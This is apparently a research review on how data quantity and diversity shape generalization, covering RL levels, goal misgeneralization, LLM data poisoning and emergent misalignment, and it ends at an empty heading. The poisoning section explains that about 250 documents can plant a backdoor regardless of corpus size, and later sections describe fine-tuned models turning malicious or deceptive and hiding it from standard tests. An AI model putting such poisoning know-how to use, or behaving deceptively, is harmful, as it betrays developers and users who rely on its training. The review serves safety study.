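Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game called CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs to generalize. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end, which is the only reward. The researchers trained each agent for 256 million steps, or actions, on either a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. An agent with the unlimited supply played about 2 million different levels. With the same number of plays, an agent limited to 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times.

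They compared a small network with a larger one based on an earlier system called IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five seeds:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
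| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the performance gap between training and new levels below two percentage points, while the smaller network needed about 16,000.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. The researchers reported that agents began to generalize at around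 500 levels. In some games the gap was small because agents did poorly on both training levels and new ones.

Wider networks generalized better after training on 500 levels. In some of the supervised experiments, however, wider transformers needed more tasks before they stopped memorizing. Extra capacity can therefore help an agent learn general skills as well as memorize individual levels.

### Threshold or gradual change?

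The scores from three games suggest that generalization improves gradually rather than in a sharp transition. In CoinRun, the larger network's score on new levels rose from 67% to 96% as the number of training levels increased fortyfold. The five runs at each setting also had similar final scores, with a standard deviation of about two points or less, so there is no sign that some runs generalized and others didn't.

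The change was even more regular in RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only its surroundings and must find a goal. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 64,000 levels, the score on new mazes rose from 68% to 98%, gaining about four to six percentage points with each doubling. At 64,000 levels, this score nearly matched the training score.

CoinRun-Platforms is a harder game with several coins scattered around each level. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on it for 2 billion steps and reported these average scores:

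| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Here the gap closed at around 6,400 training levels, but the score on new levels kept rising well past that number, so an agent can close the gap before it has mastered the game.

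These curves don't rule out a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found, which appeared only when they added more training on the same tasks. In the games, every agent within a comparison trained for the same number of steps, so the final scores can't show whether further training would improve generalization above some number of levels and worsen it below that number.

### Why more levels can improve training performance

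In supervised learning, performance on the training set usually gets worse as the set grows, because there is more to fit. In the game CoinRun-Platforms, agents' scores on their training levels fell as the number of levels grew to about 1,600, then rose as more were added. Cobbe and colleagues found the same rise in many Procgen games.

They attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. Some levels are much easier than others, and an agent that learns to jump over an obstacle in an easy level can use the skill in a hard one. With few levels, the agent can do well by memorizing each one. As the number of levels grows, memorizing gets harder, but the agent also gets more practice at skills that work across levels. The training score starts to rise when the benefit of this practice outweighs the added difficulty of memorizing.

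Easy levels also help with exploration. In a hard CoinRun level, an untrained agent may never reach the coin by chance, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. To show this, the researchers picked one especially hard level from each of eight games and trained agents on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average reward was zero in all eight games. A single level can be harder to learn than a large set that includes easier levels.

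The turning point in CoinRun-Platforms looks like the bottom of a smooth dip. The change in RandomMazes was more abrupt. The training score hardly changed with fewer levels, then rose from 93% to 98% between 4,000 and 8,000 levels. But the score on new mazes rose by its usual five or six points over the same doubling, so generalization did not start suddenly there.

### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can handle new levels skillfully and still pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game needed to close the generalization gap. The coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the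 level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have taught the agents which goal was intended.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly better than a baseline agent, which got it 55.50% of the time because a coin often lies on the path to the end of the level.

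Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

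The smallest nonzero share of pattern-breaking levels in the CoinRun experiment was 2%, so the experiment shows only that the necessary share was no higher than that. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in another. In the third, agents needed keys to open chests, and there were usually so few keys that all of them were worth collecting. With standard training, agents needed pattern-breaking levels to make up about 10% of the total in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game.

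A simple argument explains why such a threshold could exist. Let *α* be the share of levels in which the true goal and its substitute, or proxy, call for different behavior, and let rewards in each level run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average loss is at most *α*. If training ends within *ε* of the best possible average reward, it may settle on the proxy whenever

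*α* ≤ *ε*

For example, if 1% of levels break the pattern, ignoring the true goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops 0.02 short of the optimum may therefore never correct this behavior. The argument shows that goal misgeneralization can occur below this point, but not that it must.

The threshold depends on both the data and how thoroughly training optimizes the reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer on the dish game, the agents became slightly more robust to small shares of pattern-breaking levels. The researchers also tried methods that choose training levels by regret, which is the gap between an agent's reward and the best achievable reward. These methods usually picked the rare pattern-breaking levels more often than random selection would. In the corner game, they all taught agents the right goal when only 1% of the generated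 levels broke the pattern.

Even in the corner game, the transition may not be sharp. Maps of individual agents' performance show that as the share rose, the agents reached the cheese in more and more positions, instead of switching goals everywhere at once.

An agent can switch goals abruptly during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a maze with cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and later switched to going straight for the cheese. If they had stopped training before the switch, the same data would have seemed too uniform to teach the right goal.

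### Agents that adapt to new tasks

The agents in these games had to play new levels without further learning. Other agents learn in context, using their experience of a new task to improve as they perform it. *Vintix* (2025) describes such an agent trained on 87 tasks, mostly in simulated control and robotics. It improved by trial and error on some tasks but could not yet handle significantly new ones. It did no better than chance at picking objects out of a bin, and worse on a task involving a kettle. The researchers point out that earlier work used far more tasks even in toy settings. We can't tell from a single training set of 87 tasks whether a larger one would produce a sudden improvement.

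Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, directly varied the number of tasks given to agents that keep updating their weights. In their game Banyan, an agent combines objects in the right order to make a target object. The researchers separately varied the number of map layouts, the number of ways to assign objects to a recipe, and the number of recipe structures. They then switched the agent to new tasks and measured how far its success rate dropped.

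More diversity of any kind made the drop smaller, but only a greater variety of recipe structures also helped agents do better on old tasks after training on new ones. Unlike a new layout or set of objects, a new structure requires agents to do the steps in a different order. In a second game, increasing the number of object assignments from one to 1,000 reduced the drop from about 95 percentage points to about 50.

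Over ten successive sets of tasks, a small amount of diversity helped agents learn each new set. With a large amount, their success on new tasks stopped improving, although they kept getting better at old ones.

### Environments for language-model agents

In research on language models, "environment" often means a whole family of problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 environments, each a program that generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting lists or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. By this definition, all the levels of CoinRun would count as one environment, so these environment counts are not comparable with level counts.

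Zeng and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, using the same training setup each time. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models improved as the number of training environments grew. Even one environment can supply endless problems, so the researchers conclude that more data is not enough without more variety. They tested no numbers of environments between 16 and 256, so they could have missed a sharp transition in that range.

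Agents that use software tools improved over a similar range. In *Agent-World* (2026), each environment consists of a database and the tools for reading and changing it. The average score on a selection of tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The researchers also tested 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 environments, and found the largest gains between 10 and 100 and between 100 and 500. Those two steps multiplied the number of environments by ten and by five, while each later step only roughly doubled it, so a steady improvement per doubling would produce smaller gains at the end.

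*EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments and reports diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The full range is also less than a doubling, which is too narrow to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on math tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. But the two training sets also differed in the source of their problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

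None of these results shows a threshold in the number of environments for language-model agents. The models were pretrained on huge amounts of varied text, so they may have passed any threshold for basic generalization before this training began. Finding a threshold would require testing many more environment counts, spaced closely together, with several seeds at each.

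## Does a planted behavior depend on the number of examples or on their share of the data?

For backdoors, the number of examples matters far more than their share. In the largest experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. General damage to a model depends instead on the share of bad data. Share also seems to matter for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one area makes a model behave badly in others, but the evidence is less clear.

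A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular cue appears in its input, so ordinary tests usually miss it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. Language models are vulnerable to this because much of their training text comes from the public web.

### Why count and share diverge

Larger models normally train on more text. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research on pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. This table compares that share with a fixed 250 documents, at an average of 1,680 tokens each:

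| Model size | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If the share of poisoned examples matters, poisoning gets harder as models and their training sets grow. If the number matters, it gets no harder, and a bigger corpus gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents.

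### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. They trained all four model sizes in the table on the usual amount of text, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random points in training, using three seeds for each count.

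The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Models of different sizes also learned it at similar stages of training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. At any given stage, they had all seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

Model size and clean text increased together in the main comparison, so faster learning in larger models could have hidden an effect of dilution. The extra runs with the smaller models are evidence against a large effect, because varying the amount of clean text fourfold made little difference when model size was fixed.

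The researchers then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, planted a different behavior, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate (how often the model shows the behavior when the cue is present) again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they gave the same poisoned batches to copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. All three copies reached a high success rate after about four poisoned batches.

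### Fine-tuning and the position of the jump

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that adapts a pretrained model to particular tasks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate changed little with dataset size. In one experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size, so the share needed fell from 5–9% of the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

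In formulas fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number needed. In the pretraining experiment with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fitted formula did not depend on the amount of data. Other formulas could fit equally well over the tested range, so extrapolating these to much larger datasets is unreliable.

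Two later experiments located the jump more precisely. Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that the average success rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24, while a 7-billion-parameter model reached 58% with only five. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Backdoors never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did with about 1,000 or more, but their success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

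The threshold can therefore differ about fiftyfold between behaviors and training setups, even if the amount of clean data hardly affects it. It depends on how many times the model sees the examples as well as how many distinct examples there are. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten fixed examples had almost no effect on a 3-billion-parameter model after eight epochs but produced a 67% success rate after 16.

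### Why clean data offers little protection

The share of poisoned documents might not matter because adding clean data barely changes the number of training steps that include one. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the model trains on 100 documents per step. Training takes 10,000 steps, and about one in 40 includes a poisoned document. If the corpus has ten million documents and the same 250 are poisoned, training takes 100,000 steps, and about one in 400 includes a poisoned document. In both cases, about 250 steps include poisoned text, though they are further apart with the larger corpus.

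Packing the poisoned examples into fewer batches reduces the number of training steps that include them. When Souly and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the affected batches from 10% to 25% and 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior. This remains a hypothesis, and the effect appeared only when batches contained many poisoned examples, which is unlikely when a few are scattered through a large corpus. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, and it needed fewer when each step changed the weights more.

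The number of poisoned examples can decide the outcome only if the clean training steps between them do not undo what the model has learned. Clean text almost never contains the cue, so it does not directly train the model to drop the behavior, but it does weaken the behavior slowly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success rate declined over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

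Direct correction worked much faster, with 100 examples bringing the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. The number of poisoned examples therefore mostly determines whether a model learns a backdoor, while later training affects whether the backdoor persists. In the main pretraining experiment, poisoned documents appeared throughout training, so the behavior had little time to fade.

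Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn the same thing, which would help them pick up a backdoor despite the longer stretches of clean text between poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues propose this as one reason the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models and corpora grow together.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on how networks learn features. They analyze a simple classifier in which a share *π* of one class carries a cue of strength *α* and the wrong label. They then calculate how strong the cue must be for the backdoor to reach a chosen success rate. If the classifier's features are fixed, success depends on *πα*<sup>2</sup>, so the required strength is

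*α* ∝ *π*<sup>−1/2</sup>

If the classifier can learn a new feature, the poisoned examples lead it to build a detector for the cue. Success then depends on *πα*<sup>4</sup>, and the requirement becomes

*α* ∝ *π*<sup>−1/4</sup>

Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore requires a cue ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about three times as strong with learned ones. In experiments on image datasets, networks that learned features also needed a weaker cue than those with fixed features at every share tested. The theory predicts that a small poisoned share has almost no effect on accuracy when the cue is absent, which helps explain why ordinary tests miss backdoors.

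However, this theory does not show that planting a backdoor takes a constant number of examples. It assumes unlimited data, so only the share appears in its equations, and a smaller share still makes the backdoor harder to plant. The theory explains why a small share hinders planting less than older theories suggest, but not why it barely hindered it in the language-model experiments.

### How constant is the number?

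Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250 in their main experiment, so the number of examples needed could have risen almost 2.5-fold from the smallest corpus to the largest without changing which models learned the behavior. Because the corpora grew about 43-fold, the final results are compatible with a threshold that grows roughly as the fourth root of corpus size. The similar learning curves suggest that the true growth is slower.

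Even if the number of documents required grew with the fourth root of corpus size, a corpus 100 times larger than the largest one tested would require only about 800 documents, up from 250, compared with 25,000 if the requirement were a fixed share. The evidence against a fixed share is therefore stronger than the evidence for an exactly constant count.

The result is less certain to hold for frontier models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far below frontier size, and the planted behaviors were simple. More complex behaviors might need more examples, and Souly and colleagues leave open how the number depends on complexity. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a simulated version of such training, the backdoor's success rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero.

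### General damage depends on the share

Poisoned data can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of their data was corrupted. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the corrupted share *ε*:

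Δ ≈ *Cε<sup>a</sup>*

The damage changes gradually, with no threshold. If *k* of the *n* documents in a corpus are corrupted, their share is *k*/*n*, so adding clean documents reduces the damage. With *C* and *a* fixed, making the corpus 100 times larger this way reduces the damage 100-fold if *a* is 1 and tenfold if *a* is 0.5. In practice, both constants changed with model size and training time.

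The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which conflicts with a simple argument that *a* should be 2. A small corrupted share moves the best weights by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so shifting the weights slightly raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, and therefore to *ε*<sup>2</sup>. Halder and colleagues proved that the loss rises this way whenever it changes smoothly enough with the share and training reaches a well-defined minimum.

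Halder and colleagues found fractional exponents in a solvable regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner caps the influence of any one example. A high cap preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives corrupted ones more influence. The cap that best balances these effects produces a fractional exponent. If *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/*q* when examples are far more plentiful. With *q* = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33. They hypothesize that limited training time acts like the cap in language models.

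### Emergent misalignment and the share of bad data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later experiments produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, cars or careers.

For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature that the researchers had linked to toxic characters was already more active. Strengthening this feature made the original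 GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

The dataset size never changed, so the number of bad examples and their share of the data rose together, and this experiment alone can't show which of the two mattered. A threshold of 25% was also a threshold of 1,500 bad examples, and a threshold of 75% was also a threshold of 4,500.

Comparison with a later experiment suggests that the good examples helped prevent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B and other models on bad advice from the same OpenAI collection, with no good advice mixed in. Using 1% of the roughly 5,900 examples, or about 59, caused little misalignment. A random 5%, or about 295, caused slightly more than the full set, which produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. In the OpenAI experiment, 300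 bad examples among 5,700 good ones had caused no misalignment. The models, topics and grading differed, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that share matters.

Training on fewer examples for one epoch also means taking fewer training steps, so Paulo and colleagues ran a separate test in which they repeated small sets of examples to keep the number of steps equal. They had ranked the examples by their estimated influence on misalignment. Training on the top 1% produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while training on the bottom 1% produced hardly any. The 1% result in the first test was therefore partly due to too little training, but the choice of examples also mattered. With 5% of the data, misalignment rates ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples were selected.

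### Why the reported shares differ so much

In other experiments, the necessary share ranged from 1% to above 75%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports that GPT-4o showed noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of its health, finance or legal examples were wrong, and that wrong code caused no noticeable misalignment. But the paper also reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers with only 10–25% incorrect data, so its threshold is uncertain.

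Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found effects at much lower shares of bad data when they tested whether models stay honest under pressure. Adding 1% bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data lowered an honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test, Qwen's deception rate rose gradually from 19% with no bad data to 23% with 2% bad data and 26% with 20% bad data.

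The researchers report that Llama needed about 30% bad data before it became clearly more deceptive, but its deception rate was 26% with no bad data, 21% with 5%, 31% with 30% and 27% with 50%. This uneven pattern is weak evidence for a threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1–5% bad data, and describes the severity as falling in proportion to the share.

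These results can all be correct because the experiments measured different behaviors. A model may become less honest under pressure well before it gives malicious answers to ordinary questions. A score that counts only extreme answers can also stay at zero while the model is changing, as the early rise in the OpenAI team's internal feature suggests.

### When dilution hides a behavior

The effect of dilution may depend on whether the input shows when the bad behavior applies. Suppose 5% of the answers in a training set are bad and nothing in the questions distinguishes them. A model then minimizes its average loss by giving bad answers a probability of 5%. If a cue marks every bad example, the model minimizes its loss by giving a bad answer whenever the cue is present and a good one otherwise, even if the marked examples make up only 0.05% of the data. The share of bad examples therefore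 limits how often the model produces an unmarked behavior, while learning a marked one mainly requires enough training on the cue.

The OpenAI team's explanation of emergent misalignment fits this argument. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one because that character makes those answers more likely. If most examples are good, behaving like this character everywhere would raise the loss on most of the data. The loss would be lower if the model took on the character only in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

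Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this kind of confinement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, and GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1%. The results were very different when the prompt shared features with the coding examples:

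| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, prompts resembling the bad data | GPT-4.1, prompts resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Increasing the share 4.5-fold made little difference to GPT-4o in this setting, and some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. The diluted behavior was therefore somewhat like a backdoor, although nobody had planted a cue. On some questions misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share, differences that were not visible in the averages. The researchers found the same patterns when they trained six models with different seeds at three of the shares.

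This result also complicates attempts to repair such models. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to remove misalignment on their standard questions. But Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. These models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code data.

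## How can the effect of data be separated from training time and compute?

Researchers can separate these effects by varying both the number of distinct training items and how often the network sees each one, then checking whether the threshold stays in place as training gets longer. Most experiments instead give every run the same number of steps, so adding items means the network sees each one less often. At least one apparent threshold found this way disappeared when training continued.

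### Items, exposures and total training

Every training run obeys an identity:

batch size × steps = total examples processed = distinct items × exposures per item

An item can be an example, a task or an environment, and the exposures are an average over all items. An experimenter who changes the number of items must therefore also change the exposures, the total or both. Suppose a network fails to generalize after training 100 times on each of 1,000 examples. There are several ways to continue:

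| Run | Distinct examples | Exposures of each | Total processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| More examples, same number of steps | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| More examples, same number of epochs | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Same examples, longer training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a network generalizes when trained on more examples for the same number of steps, the cause could be the extra examples or that each example is repeated less often. If the number of epochs is kept the same instead, the cause could be the extra examples or the longer training. Training longer on the original examples helps to separate these last two causes, because if the network still fails to generalize, longer training is not enough by itself.

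For a network of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the total number of examples processed, so fixing compute has the same effect as fixing the number of steps at a given batch size. If network size also varies, a larger network processes fewer examples for the same compute, which adds another possible cause of a transition.

### Practice per task in the regression experiment

In the main regression experiment, Raventós and colleagues trained every network on the same number of sequences, 128 million, so the practice per task varied enormously:

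| Training tasks | Sequences per task |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2,000,000 |
| 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) | 7,800 |
| 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) | 122 |

The networks trained on 64 tasks, which memorized them, received over 16,000 times as much training on each task as the networks with the most tasks. Too little training on each task could therefore explain why networks with many tasks did not memorize them.

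The runs that used different batch sizes but the same total number of sequences do not answer this objection, because more tasks still meant fewer training sequences for each task.

Adding data while keeping the tasks fixed is a better test. With 2<sup>14</sup> tasks, doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 raised the number of training sequences per task from 7,800 to 15,600 and moved the network away from ridge regression. With 2<sup>15</sup> tasks, doubling it from 512 to 1,024 gave the same increase in sequences per task but moved the network towards ridge regression. The number of sequences per task therefore can't explain the difference by itself, though a network might need more sequences per task when there are more tasks.

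The longest runs, which used a smaller network, address that possibility. Quadrupling the length of training did not move the threshold. If the time before a network turned away from ridge regression had kept growing as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, the extra training would have been enough for networks with about 19 times as many tasks to turn (4<sup>1/0.47</sup> ≈ 19).

This rules out a simple continuation of the trend, but the time needed to memorize could still rise much more steeply near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues found such a rise in their Markov chain networks. By their formula, memorizing takes 400 times as long with 6,900 chains as with 5,000. Training four times as long could easily end before memorization that is delayed this much.

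### The dataset size that makes learning fastest

The smallest dataset from which a network can generalize is not always the one from which it generalizes fastest. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, measured the two sizes separately. Their main task came from sequence alignment, a method for comparing strings such as DNA by lining up their letters and allowing gaps. The network received two strings of five letters and had to write out a six-by-six table of scores. Each entry is the best score for aligning the first *i* letters of one string with the first *j* letters of the other:

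*M*<sub>i,j</sub> = max(*M*<sub>i−1,j−1</sub> + *s*, *M*<sub>i−1,j</sub> − 5, *M*<sub>i,j−1</sub> − 5)

Here *s* is 5 if the two current letters match and −4 if they don't, and each gap subtracts 5 from the score. An answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right.

The researchers trained small transformers on 200 to 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings, usually with five seeds for each size. They recorded how many training steps each network needed to reach 98% accuracy on new pairs. The critical dataset size was the smallest at which any run succeeded, and the optimal size was the one at which networks needed the fewest steps on average.

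For the alignment tables, the optimal training set size was in the middle of the range, and larger sets took more updates. This also happened with different numbers of layers and other batch sizes, and when the researchers scored individual entries instead of whole tables. But when networks multiplied three-digit numbers, more examples first reduced the number of updates and then made little difference. Larger training sets did slow the learning of multiplication when the network had to write out the intermediate products, though that test used four-digit numbers.

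The slowdown disappears when training time is measured in epochs. Larger sets needed fewer passes through the data, but each pass took more updates. For example, at 160 examples per update, a network that learns from 10,000 examples in 160 epochs needs 10,000 updates, while one that learns from 100,000 examples in 40 epochs needs 25,000. The result therefore concerns the number of updates needed for training and does not mean that more data makes the final network worse.

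### False thresholds from limited training

Each run in the alignment experiment stopped after 50,000 updates, and the researchers calculated the average number of updates only from networks that had reached the target accuracy by then. If two of five runs reach the target, after 30,000 and 40,000 updates, their average is 35,000. But the average for all five must be above 44,000, because the other three would each need more than 50,000.

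A limit on training can also create a false threshold. If networks need 40,000 updates with one training set and 60,000 with another, stopping between those points makes the first set seem to allow generalization and the second seem to prevent it. When learning is fastest at an intermediate size, false thresholds can appear at both ends of the range. Even the critical size depends on the number of seeds and the length of the runs, because increasing either can lower it but never raise it.

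Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found a clear case. They trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million modulo 67. Every run processed 600 million examples in total, drawn from training sets of different sizes:

| Distinct examples | Average exposures | Runs reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 0 of 5 |
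| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 0 of 30 |

The training budget set the apparent upper limit on dataset size, somewhere between 50 and 100 million examples, beyond which networks seemed unable to learn the task. When the researchers extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of 19 networks with the 100-million set learned it. By then they had seen each example about 20 times, within the range of 12 to 24 exposures at which smaller sets had worked. None of the networks with unlimited fresh examples learned the task even after 2 billion, and it is unknown whether they would have done so later.

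The lower limit, between 10 and 25 million examples, is more likely to reflect the data. Networks trained on 10 million or fewer overfitted, meaning their loss on new examples rose while their training loss kept falling. But each of those dataset sizes had only five runs. If the true success rate were 28%, as with 50 million examples, all five runs at a given size would still fail about one time in five.

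Charton and Kempe also trained networks to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the best dataset size grew with the length of training. After 30 million training examples, counting repeats, the smallest sets, of 1 and 5 million, gave the best results. The 10-million set was best between 150 and 300 million, and the 25-million set was best from 450 million to about a billion. After a billion examples, networks trained on the 25-million set identified an average of 62 of the first 100 possible divisors, compared with 27 for networks that always received fresh examples.

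An average number of exposures can also hide large differences between examples. In another experiment, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000 and the rest were new. During training on 600 million examples, the network saw each of the 50,000 about 3,000 times and most others only once. It identified 67 divisors, compared with 25 when all the examples were new. The researchers chose the repeated examples at random, and picking supposedly more useful ones made little difference.

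### Why a smaller training set can speed up learning

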